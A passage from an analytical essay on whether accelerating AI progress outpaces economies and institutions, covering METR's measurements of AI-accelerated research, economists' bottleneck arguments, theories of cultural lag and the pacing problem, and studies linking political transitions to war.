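Recent growth has been faster than the average since 2019. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The revision came from a larger set of tasks, which lowered the estimates for some older models and raised those for some recent ones, so it does not show that progress sped up between the two calculations. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

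A long horizon on these tasks does not mean that AI can do any job of the same length. METR says that its tasks suit a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the background, and that AI scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In a sharper critique, *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin complains that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes or require working with others, and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. Ord adds that the horizon could become infinite without infinite intelligence, because a system would only have to complete tasks of the kind METR uses, at any length, without failing.

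Drawing on data from inside AI companies, the writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that systems at OpenAI and Google managed much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's trend implied. He also found that, when he required success 80 percent of the time, the length of the tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that trend predicted. METR's figures are good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined software tasks, but weaker evidence of how soon AI can run a research programme.

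METR tested the feedback loop more directly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined the company's records on training, computing and unreleased models and carried out about 15 interviews. They concluded in their 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

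The change in benchmark scores is the number closest to a measurement. Anthropic combines many test results into a single index, and since October 2025 that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models affected this estimate. An earlier calculation in one of Anthropic's model reports gave 1.7.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible for the current speed-up. METR inferred that the use of AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of it, but stressed that this share was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may overstate the real gain. It added that progress before October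 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that METR's staff disagreed about some of the conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

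Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's research would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, 12 times as much research labour multiplies the rate of progress by only about 3.5.

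People can also save time on work that matters little. Describing a survey of AI users in May, METR (2026) distinguished how much faster people worked from how much more value they produced. Speed can increase more than value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. A reader commenting on an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa gave an example of a related limit. If researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, and every project needs both in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding can only double their output.

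A doubled rate of progress shows that AI now contributes substantially to AI research, which was still in doubt a year earlier, but not that λ exceeds β. Adding a large amount of AI labour to a human research team raises the rate of progress whatever the value of β, just as hiring more people would. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate then keeps rising without outside help. Otherwise it falls back unless computing power or AI's share of the work keeps increasing.

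Anthropic says Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation of such figures suggests that full automation may be less than a year away. The trend makes this a serious possibility, but it covers only a short period, and the last tasks left to humans may be the hardest to automate. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing for the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

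### Whether fast AI means a fast economy

Even if AI improves explosively, economic output would grow at a similar pace only if AI could speed up most of what the economy does, including work that involves physical materials, waiting and people. In a 2005 review, republished as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), the economist John Quiggin wrote that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* had taken six weeks to reach him in Australia by post, as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's time. Anyone with an Internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

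Scientific research could become uneven in a similar way. If AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Researchers with more ideas to choose from can test the best ones first, which raises the value of each experiment. But laboratories, equipment and the time cells take to grow still limit the number of experiments. AI would have to ease those limits too before discoveries could increase as fast as hypotheses.

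Slow adoption could delay AI's economic effects even where AI can do the work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can progress very fast while the later stages take decades. Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers.

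Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there need experience of how a system fails before they can rely on it. This is a good reason to expect a long delay in hospitals or power stations, however regulators respond, but a weaker one in software, where a company can give a new tool to all its staff in a day.

Slow adoption limits progress even less inside AI companies. Claude's share of research at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in about six months, because the company that developed the tool was also using it. AI could therefore help improve AI quickly while most businesses change slowly. The wider economy would limit this process mainly by failing to supply what AI companies need, such as electricity, new factories and enough revenue or investment to pay for them.

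Quiggin's main argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) concerns demand. Very cheap computing could have two opposite effects. If computers went on doing much the same things as before, but almost for free, computing would shrink as a share of spending and contribute less and less to growth. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would start to improve at the speed of computing. This had already happened in communications, where productivity growth jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent.

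The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price of computing is P and the elasticity is ε, the amount people buy varies as P^(−ε), so their spending varies as P^(1−ε). Quiggin considered a thousandfold improvement over twenty years. If the price falls to a thousandth of its starting level, spending on computing rises about fourfold when ε is 1.2 and falls to about a quarter when ε is 0.8. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps computing's share of the economy constant, so Quiggin called steady growth a knife-edge. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be slightly above 1.

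One of Quiggin's readers objected that the elasticity is a symptom, not a cause. If computers can take over nearly every task, people will buy far more computing as it gets cheaper, but if they can do only some tasks, demand will eventually level off. This seems right, and it means the elasticity measured in 2005 is a poor guide to the present, because AI has greatly widened the range of tasks computers can do. Quiggin's argument is still useful for judging whether AI is about to transform the economy. If it were, spending on AI should keep rising as a share of output even while the price of a given ability falls sharply.

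William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, turned this kind of reasoning into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). On the production side, the outcome depends mainly on how easily businesses can substitute computers and software for workers and other inputs. If substitution is easy enough, businesses respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that growth accelerates and the capital share of national income, the part that goes to the owners of machines and other assets, rises towards 100 percent. If substitution is difficult, shortages of the other inputs limit output, and most of the income goes to the people who supply them.

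An approaching singularity should therefore show up in economic statistics well before growth becomes explosive. Capital's share of income should rise, computers and software should make up a growing part of all capital, and productivity growth should accelerate. Nordhaus found that most of his tests for a singularity failed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away. Productivity growth had not accelerated.

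Later figures for output show a similar pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checked Kurzweil's economic forecasts and found only two years in which American output grew by more than 3.5 percent. These were 2004, when the housing bubble began, and 2021, when the economy recovered from the pandemic. Neither reflected the change in long-run growth that Kurzweil expected.

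These results count against his claim that information technology was already transforming growth. They are much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because Nordhaus's data end before companies had AI agents that could do a day's skilled work. Nordhaus's tests also rely on slow-moving averages for whole countries. If AI improved as quickly as METR's figures suggest, and firms could use it to replace most kinds of labour, the change might be well under way before it showed in the capital share. But if AI progress stays fast for several years and none of Nordhaus's measures moves, that would be strong evidence that bottlenecks outside computing control the pace of the economy.

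## Why institutions fall behind

When people adopt a technology slowly, laws and organisations have time to adjust to it. The third step of the combined argument is that they usually need more time than they get. This institutional lag could occur because adjustment is slow, or because old arrangements collapse before anyone has finished building new ones.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the best-known term for slow adjustment, "cultural lag". He distinguished material things, such as machines and factories, from the laws and customs that people use to live with them. Laws and customs change after material conditions do, sometimes decades later, and until then people live under rules suited to the earlier conditions.

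Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents. Accidents were few when people worked with hand tools, and an injured person could sue whoever had been negligent. Powered machinery made accidents common, and from about 1840 courts accepted three defences that protected employers. An injured worker could lose his case because he had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, because he had been partly careless himself, or because a fellow worker had caused the accident. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44 percent of the injured workers received nothing.

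Workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit, was a much better arrangement. Germany had it in 1884. In the United States, only five state laws were in force at the start of 1912, but ten years later 42 of the 48 states had one. Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws since sometime between 1850 and 1870 and dated their general adoption to about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. By applying later accident rates to earlier employment figures, he estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

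He listed several causes of lag. Sometimes nobody has invented a suitable arrangement, though that cannot explain the American delay over accidents, because the United States could have copied the German plan. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers needed the new laws, but representatives of the whole society had to pass them and industry had to bear much of the cost. People also grow attached to institutions and defend them for their own sake.

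Ogburn also connected lag with acceleration. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought inventions tend to accumulate exponentially because each new one increases the number of possible combinations. If inventions come faster and legislatures still meet every two years, more changes pile up between sessions.

The writer Alvin Toffler extended the idea to individuals in his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*. Ogburn had compared how fast different parts of society change, whereas Toffler argued that change in any direction can also come faster than people can respond to it, leaving them stressed and disoriented. If he was right, better-organised institutions would not be enough, because the people who run them would be overwhelmed too.

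### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call much the same delay the "pacing problem". In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. His abstract for *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* adds that the law may even be slowing down, with gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. Some problems therefore fall under outdated rules, and others get no meaningful oversight.

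Regulators traditionally ask whether a product is safe and whether it works. Marchant points out that new technologies also raise questions about privacy, autonomy and the enhancement of human abilities, which lie outside traditional regulation. Agencies would need broader legal powers, as well as greater speed, to address them.

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends soft law for AI, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and standards that courts don't enforce directly. He concedes that it is far from perfect. Organisations can agree on soft law quickly because no legislature has to pass it, but for the same reason companies can often ignore standards they dislike.

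Some of the delay is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* explains that regulators who act at the first sign of a new technology may waste their effort if it fails to catch on, or may write rules that are too strict or too lax. Waiting for better information is sensible in such cases, so a gap between a technology and its rules does not prove that an institution has failed. But waiting helps less if the technology has changed by the time regulators understand the first version.

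### Breaking is quicker than building

A slow institution can still do most of its old work. The danger is greater if it stops working before its replacement starts. A newspaper can lose its advertisers within a few years because each can leave on its own. Building a replacement takes longer because many people have to agree on a design, find money, train staff and win the public's trust, which depends on a record of good performance.

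Suppose an old institution loses 40 percent of its remaining capacity every year, while its replacement gains 10 percent of the capacity it still lacks. Together they have 70 percent of the original capacity after one year, 47 percent after four years and 66 percent after ten. The strong form of the transition claim describes this dip in the middle. If the two rates were equal, the total would never fall. It is uncertain how often old institutions decline so much faster than their replacements develop, because the writers who made the idea famous argued mainly from historical cases and did not measure the two rates.

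The most quoted description of such a period comes from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist imprisoned by Mussolini's government. In a 1930 note, included in *Selections from Prison Notebooks*, he wrote that a ruling class is "leading" while people accept its ideas and merely "dominant" once it has to rely on force. The crisis, he continued, is that "the old is dying and the new cannot be born", and in this interregnum many "morbid symptoms" appear. The popular version that ends with a "time of monsters" is by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, as he acknowledges in *How the left misread Gramsci* (2025).

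Gramsci thought the new order was late because it was obstructed, not because building takes time. The old generations in power were losing their authority, but barriers kept the people who could have replaced them from leading. A better design or a few more years would not have solved that problem.

The historian Adam Tooze objects that talk of an interregnum assumes history has a known direction and a new order is on its way. Achcar (2024), in *A Critique of Adam Tooze's Take on Gramsci*, replies that Gramsci's "cannot be born" does not mean "not yet born", and that Gramsci saw favourable conditions for communism but expressed no confidence that it must win. This is a good defence of Gramsci, but Tooze's objection still applies to anyone who assumes that a present upheaval will lead to a settled order, since it could also be the start of lasting disorder.

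The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Political Development and Political Decay* (1965) that in much of the world people were entering politics far faster than they were building organisations that could handle their demands. He called these two processes mobilisation and institutionalisation. The idea goes back to Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote that the art of associating together must improve as fast as people become more equal.

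Samuel Huntington argued in his 1968 book *Political Order in Changing Societies* that economic growth, social change and better government could work against one another. American scholars of the time believed that the three advanced together, as Fukuyama (2011) recounts in *Samuel Huntington's Legacy*. New groups that find no place in the political system become frustrated, and politics can break down into what Huntington called praetorianism, in which students riot, workers strike and soldiers stage coups.

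Huntington reported that violence and other destabilising events were five times as frequent between 1955 and 1962 as between 1948 and 1954, and that 64 of 84 countries had become less stable. Disorder rose during a period of rapid social change, but these figures do not establish that the change caused it. Colonial rule was also ending in many countries, and foreign powers were interfering as part of the Cold War, so testing the theory requires statistical comparisons between countries.

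He concluded that political order had to come before wide participation. According to Fukuyama, this laid the groundwork for the strategy of "authoritarian transition", in which a modernising dictatorship establishes order and the rule of law before democracy follows. Gramsci's account suggests a risk in this advice, since the people in power may prolong the crisis by keeping their successors out.

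Technology matters only indirectly in Huntington's theory, when it draws people into politics, for instance by spreading news or destroying jobs. A technology that changed laboratories but not most people's lives would not create the gap he described.

### Perez's half-century surges

The Venezuelan scholar Carlota Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, divides the history of capitalism since the 1770s into five technological revolutions. Each begins with an installation period of two or three decades, when financiers invest heavily in the new technology with little government restraint. A crash ends the boom, and the recession that follows is the turning point. If governments then create suitable rules and policies, a deployment period spreads the benefits across the economy for another two or three decades.

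| Revolution | Start | Turning point | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, water power and canals | 1771 | 1793–97 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
| Information and communications | 1971 | From 2007 | Not yet, in 2012 |

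Perez considers some early lag useful, because loose control lets businesses try out many uses of a technology. The drawback is that some regions and industries grow rich while others decline. Just before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, the richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income, compared with about a third in the 1950s and 1960s.

Perez attributes the delay to resistance from people who succeeded under the old system. In a passage from her 2002 book, quoted in the technology newsletter Stratechery, she writes that installation begins with a battle against "the power of the old", which is based in existing businesses and institutions. How long the turning point lasts then depends on politics. Perez suggests that resistance to the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of public spending and regulation, helped to prolong the American slump of the 1930s. Government and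 industry learned to cooperate only during the Second World War.

The latest turning point in Perez's scheme began in 2007, yet in Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025) she still describes the next golden age as a future possibility. This turning point has therefore lasted at least 18 years, longer than any earlier one. Institutions may have become slower, but Perez sets no limit on how long a turning point can last, so a golden age that fails to arrive could never prove her wrong.

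The intervals between the starts of her revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, so they do not show revolutions arriving ever faster either. She regards AI as the latest addition to the information revolution that began in 1971. Her history is therefore evidence that the middle of a transition is troubled, but not that change is accelerating.

### The gap in numbers

A toy model shows how institutional lag and acceleration combine. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let g be the pace of technological change, with g = 1 for an ordinary year at the start. The gap G is the amount of change to which institutions have not yet adjusted. Each year they close a fraction λ of it:

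dG/dt = g − λG

The gap stops growing when institutions adjust as fast as new change arrives, which happens at G = g/λ. If g is 1 and λ is 0.1, the gap settles at 10, so institutions are ten years late and ten ordinary years' worth of change behind. They stay ten years late at any other steady pace, but if technology moves ten times as fast, those ten years contain a hundred ordinary years' worth of change.

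If g itself grows exponentially at a rate r, the gap approaches g/(λ + r), so it eventually grows as fast as g does, without limit. All the cases in the table start from a gap of 10, with λ fixed at 0.1. The last column uses Kurzweil's assumption that the pace of progress doubles every decade.

| Years from the start | Steady pace | Pace jumps to ten times as fast | Pace doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
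| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 67 | 13 |
| 20 | 10 | 88 | 24 |
| 30 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| 50 | 10 | 99 | 189 |

If institutions close the same fraction of their gap with technology each year, a single jump in the pace of change opens a large gap that eventually levels off. Only continuing acceleration widens the gap without limit, so the claim that transitions are dangerous is stronger if technological change is accelerating. But continuing acceleration also weakens the promise of safety afterwards, because the gap narrows only if technology slows down or institutions speed up. If change accelerated forever and institutions kept closing the same fraction of the gap, society would never reach a settled order.

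How much harm a gap causes depends on what the rules govern. Rules about typefaces could be a century out of date without hurting anyone, while a one-year gap in the control of a new weapon could be disastrous.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI researchers will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. To show what this might mean for political decisions, the paper asks readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours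 would have been quite different and far riskier.

Accelerating technological change is dangerous because people and institutions do not keep pace with it. If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, events would take the same course in less time. But people cannot learn or deliberate ten times as fast, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. Forethought compares this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

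The thought experiment overstates the pressure in one respect. Much of what it compresses, including the Cuban missile crisis and the end of the colonial empires, consisted of people arguing, organising and deciding. If people cannot speed up, many political events cannot either. The American and Soviet governments had 13 days in 1962 partly because both chose to wait, although a long-range missile could reach its target in well under an hour. Faster research would bring new weapons sooner, but it would shorten negotiations only if those weapons forced quicker decisions, as von Neumann feared they would.

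Forethought argues that waiting for superintelligent AI to solve the hard problems would mean missing some opportunities. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials and company heads often stay in their posts for years, so early choices may decide who is in charge throughout the acceleration. Some bargains are also possible only before superintelligent AI arrives. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, the winner no longer has that reason to share.

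### Late by whose standard?

Calling an institution late requires a judgment about what it should have done and by when, and Ogburn admitted that this was often a matter of opinion. He suggested, for example, that the Hopi of Arizona were lagging because they still lived on top of steep mesas. The site had been useful during raids, but those had ended fifty years earlier, and women had to carry water up several hundred feet. Some Hopi families still live on the mesas. An outsider who calls this lag has to assume that convenience matters more than the families' reasons for staying.

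*Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept of cultural lag, argues that the concept survived such criticism because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. The pacing problem can be used the same way. A company that wants lighter rules and a campaigner who wants stricter ones can both complain that the law has fallen behind.

Comparing countries avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require knowing the ideal date for a reform. The United States adopted workmen's compensation about thirty years after Germany. But the comparison measures only how far one country trails another, and it still assumes that the earlier country made the right choice. Perez notes that mass production supported Keynesian democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, so a society can adjust to a technology in several ways, including terrible ones.

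### How the gap can close

Institutions can also narrow the gap by changing technology. Once compensation laws made accidents expensive, employers had a stronger reason to prevent them. In a group of American iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, although Ogburn did not attribute the whole decline to the laws. Perez told Lebdioui that what is technologically feasible always exceeds what is socially acceptable, and that the state often decides the outcome through regulation. If a government changes which products companies develop, it may have less adjusting to do later.

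Reform also tends to come in bursts, unlike the steady adjustment in the toy model. American states did very little about compensation for forty years, and then nearly all acted within ten. Perez thinks capitalism makes significant changes only in a major crisis, and gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when businesses turned to the state for help and governments paid part of people's wages. Institutions may therefore be able to adjust faster under pressure than their record in quiet times suggests. But by the time a crisis speeds up reform, some of the harm has already happened. A crisis can also produce bad institutions, as when the slump of the 1930s helped bring Hitler to power.

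New tools could help institutions adjust faster. If λ in the toy model doubled every decade along with the pace of technology, the gap would stay at 10. AI could plausibly remove some of the causes of lag that Ogburn listed, for example by designing new arrangements or comparing other countries' laws. Forethought also hopes for AI systems that forecast the effects of policies, find agreements between rivals and verify treaties. None of this makes a legislature meet more often or persuades the people who would lose from a reform to accept it.

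Institutions also fall behind when they lack access to AI tools. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available AI models in early 2025. The companies they regulate usually face fewer restrictions, so AI may speed up those companies' work before it speeds up the work of regulators.

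## Whether political transitions cause more war

Changes of political regime provide the best evidence on the claim that transition periods are dangerous, because there have been many since 1800 and historians have recorded the wars that followed. Much of the research starts from Huntington's idea that a country becomes unstable when people enter politics faster than its institutions can absorb them.

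Huntington expected the most unrest where cities, schools and the mass media raised people's expectations faster than economic growth could satisfy them. Kelley (1972), in *Socioeconomic Modernization, Political Institutionalization and Instability in European Politics*, tested this idea on unrest within 27 European societies between 1952 and 1965. Simple correlations did not show the pattern. When Kelley controlled for each society's level of development, the gap between expectations and growth was weakly linked to unrest. The pace of change mattered only below a certain level of modernisation, which most of Eastern Europe and several Western countries had not yet reached. Kelley introduced this threshold to explain discrepancies in the data, so the same data cannot confirm it. If the threshold is real, rapid change destabilises less developed societies but not highly developed ones.

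In the best-known study of this question, *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, Mansfield and Snyder (2002) argued that countries are especially likely to go to war after moving from autocracy to partial democracy with weak institutions. Their claim set off a long dispute, partly because the answer depends on how researchers define a transition.

### Scoring regimes

Mansfield and Snyder used Polity, a dataset that scores each country's regime every year. Its coders look at how competitive and open the choice of a leader is, what limits the leader faces, how freely groups compete in politics and how far rules regulate that competition. They give each country a democracy score and an autocracy score, both from 0 to 10. Subtracting the autocracy score from the democracy score gives a number between −10 and 10. A country above 6 is a democracy, one below −6 is an autocracy,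 and one in between is an anocracy.

A transition occurs when a country crosses one of these lines. Mansfield and Snyder call democratisation incomplete when it takes a country from autocracy to anocracy, and complete when it ends in full democracy. A country at −7 needs only a small change to cross a line, so they also tried cut-offs of 5 and 4 and got similar results.

These labels can mislead. "Incomplete" covers countries that have stopped halfway as well as countries that are still moving. "Complete" includes slow transitions, such as when a country becomes a democracy after decades as an anocracy.

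Mansfield and Snyder regard democratisation as gradual, so they compare a country's regimes five years apart and look for a war in the following year. For a war in 1900, they would compare the regime in 1894 with the regime in 1899. In earlier work they allowed much longer delays, and linked Britain's Reform Act of 1832 to the Crimean War, which Britain entered in 1854. Critics objected that events at the start of so long a period were unlikely to affect foreign policy at its end.

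### The size of the effect

The 2002 study covers the years 1816 to 1992 and includes colonial wars as well as wars between states. Its main analysis has 9,229 observations, each for one country in one year. The statistical model also accounts for whether the country was a major power, whether it was in a civil war and how evenly the major powers shared military and economic strength.

Mansfield and Snyder measured institutional strength with an index of central authority that runs from 0 to 10. The table gives their estimates of the yearly chance that a country enters a war, assuming it is not a major power and has no civil war. The last column is calculated from their published coefficients.

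| Central authority | Incomplete democratisation | Complete democratisation | No change of regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

Incomplete democratisation makes war nearly five times as likely when central authority is very weak. The effect shrinks quickly as authority grows and disappears at an authority score of about 5.2. The sample average is 5.6, so the model implies no added danger from incomplete democratisation in a country with average institutions.

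The index of authority is also an imperfect measure of good institutions. A country gains points for clear rules on political competition and choosing leaders, but also for having a leader with few constraints and local governments with little independence. A well-run state and a highly centralised one can therefore both score high, and the results do not show which of these qualities prevents war.

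### Why elites might choose war

When an autocracy breaks down, generals, landowners and favoured businesses keep much of their power but need popular support. New politicians need it too, and parties, legislatures and courts are still weak. Mansfield and Snyder argue that both groups turn to nationalism because it attracts a mass following without making leaders fully answerable to voters. It also gives leaders an excuse to exclude their opponents as enemies of the nation.

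Leaders can then lose control of the policies they have encouraged. In Germany before 1914, landowners supported the larger navy that industrialists wanted, and industrialists supported high tariffs on farm goods in return. The two policies antagonised several neighbours. Middle-class nationalists then argued that if Germany was surrounded by enemies, as the government claimed, the government was doing too little about it. To keep up with these critics, the government provoked crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. In a mature democracy, the people such policies would harm can learn about the risks more easily and vote the government out.

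Chile went through a similar sequence before it fought Bolivia and Peru in 1879. Five years earlier it had given the vote to all men who owned property, which made the president more dependent on Congress and public opinion. A slump then brought unemployed workers into the capital, and the opposition accused President Aníbal Pinto of cowardice in a territorial dispute with Argentina. When Bolivia sharply raised taxes on Chilean nitrate companies, mining interests planted press stories calling for war. Pinto hoped to avoid a war but declared one to stay in office. The case fits the theory well, but the slump and the valuable nitrate might have led to war even without the wider vote.

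If the theory is right, democratising countries should start wars, not just be attacked while they are weak. Mansfield and Snyder found that incomplete democratisers were more likely to start wars, but only when they measured regime change over seven to ten years. With their usual five-year period, the effect was not statistically significant. They suggest that elites need time to spread nationalist ideas. A bigger problem for the theory is that central authority made no detectable difference to whether democratising countries started wars, although weak institutions are supposed to make partial democratisation dangerous.

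Complete democratisation also carried a risk at first. Mansfield and Snyder counted how many of three features of a regime had become fully democratic: political competition, the choice of leaders and the limits on their power. When they measured change over one year, each feature that had become fully democratic multiplied a country's odds of starting a war by about 3.5. Over two years it multiplied the odds by about 2.2, and over longer periods the effect disappeared.

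Mansfield and Snyder's example is Turkey, which restored elections in 1973 and invaded Cyprus in 1974. Its governing coalition joined social democrats with Islamists, who agreed on little except a firm policy on Cyprus. They accept that another kind of Turkish government might also have invaded, since Greek nationalists had just staged a coup on the island. Their figures therefore suggest that a country that democratises completely still faces a greater danger of war, but only briefly.

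### One collapsing empire

Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, examined which countries accounted for the main result. They found very few cases in which an incomplete democratiser with weak institutions took part in a war, and that the statistical link between incomplete democratisation and war depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

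The model counts a war once for every country that enters it, so one regional collapse can look like several pieces of evidence. In 1912 and 1913, Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro fought the Ottomans and then one another over the empire's European territory. Mansfield and Snyder cited Serbia in the years before these Balkan Wars as an example of their theory. They also checked whether their results held without the years of the two world wars and the Korean War, but they kept the Balkan Wars in the data.

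Mansfield and Snyder replied in *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions* (2009) that rising mass participation and weak institutions give both old and new elites a motive and an opportunity to exploit nationalism. They applied the argument to civil as well as international wars. The theory may well describe what happened in the Balkans, but the empire's collapse also left territory with no accepted owner, which neighbouring states had reason to fight over whatever their form of government. A result that depends on this one episode cannot establish a general rule about partial democracies.

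### Other ways to measure a transition

*Democratization in Conflict Studies* (Bernhard, Örsün and Bayer, 2016) tested whether the result holds with other measures of regime change. Some of its nine measures treat democracy as a matter of degree, and others as a category with minimum requirements, such as competitive elections with wide voting rights.

The datasets largely agree about which countries are democratic, but they often disagree about which are in transition. The correlations between their democracy scores were all above 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. When Bernhard and colleagues used the same datasets to identify complete transitions, most correlations fell to between 0.3 and 0.5. For incomplete democratisation, the average was about 0.2.

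This drop can occur because a good measure of democracy can still be a poor measure of democratisation. Suppose two measures of democracy have a correlation of 0.94, each with random errors that are independent from year to year, and countries' true scores have a correlation of 0.95 with their true scores five years later. The two measures of five-year change then have a correlation of only 0.44. Most countries change little in five years, so errors account for more than half of the variation in measured change.

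Bernhard and colleagues studied pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. Using Polity data for 1952 to 1985, they reproduced Mansfield and Snyder's finding that incomplete democratisation makes military disputes more likely, but none of their other measures gave that result.

They then extended the period, at its longest to 1816–2001, and looked at five kinds of conflict, from threats of force to full wars. Five of their measures distinguish complete from incomplete transitions. Testing each measure against each kind of conflict gives 25 tests for each kind of transition. The table shows how many results were statistically significant.

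| Transition | Tests showing more conflict | Tests showing less conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete democratisation | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Complete democratisation | 7 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Incomplete move towards autocracy | 6 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Complete move to autocracy | 18 of 25 | None reported |

The tests overlap, because every war also counts as a military dispute and two of the five measures are successive versions of Polity. The 18 positive results are therefore weaker evidence than 18 independent studies would be. Three other measures record only the direction of change, and when these were used, moves towards autocracy raised the risk in only 2 of 15 tests. The evidence is stronger overall for autocratic change, but it also depends on the measure.

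For war itself, Bernhard and colleagues found no sign that democratisation raises the risk. The one significant result pointed the other way.

Mansfield and Snyder claimed in 2002 that incomplete democratisation is dangerous when institutions are weak, and these findings do not directly refute that. Bernhard and colleagues estimated the average effect of incomplete democratisation across all institutions, and Mansfield and Snyder's own figures imply little or no effect at the average level of central authority. Their claim could still be true, but Narang and Nelson object that very few wars fit it.

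The result for autocracy is a different problem for their theory. They expected no extra wars when a country becomes more autocratic, because leaders who restrict political participation have less need to compete for nationalist support. If change in either direction is dangerous, the cause may be something more general, such as uncertainty about who is in charge. That would support the claim that transitions cause war but weaken the explanation based on mass politics. But leaders may also tighten control because they already expect a conflict.

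### Civil war and the middle of the scale

Anocracies, or partial democracies, have appeared more prone to civil war than either autocracies or democracies. This may be because partial democracy is dangerous in itself, or because many anocracies are in transition. The two explanations are easy to confuse because a country moving from autocracy to democracy usually passes through anocracy.

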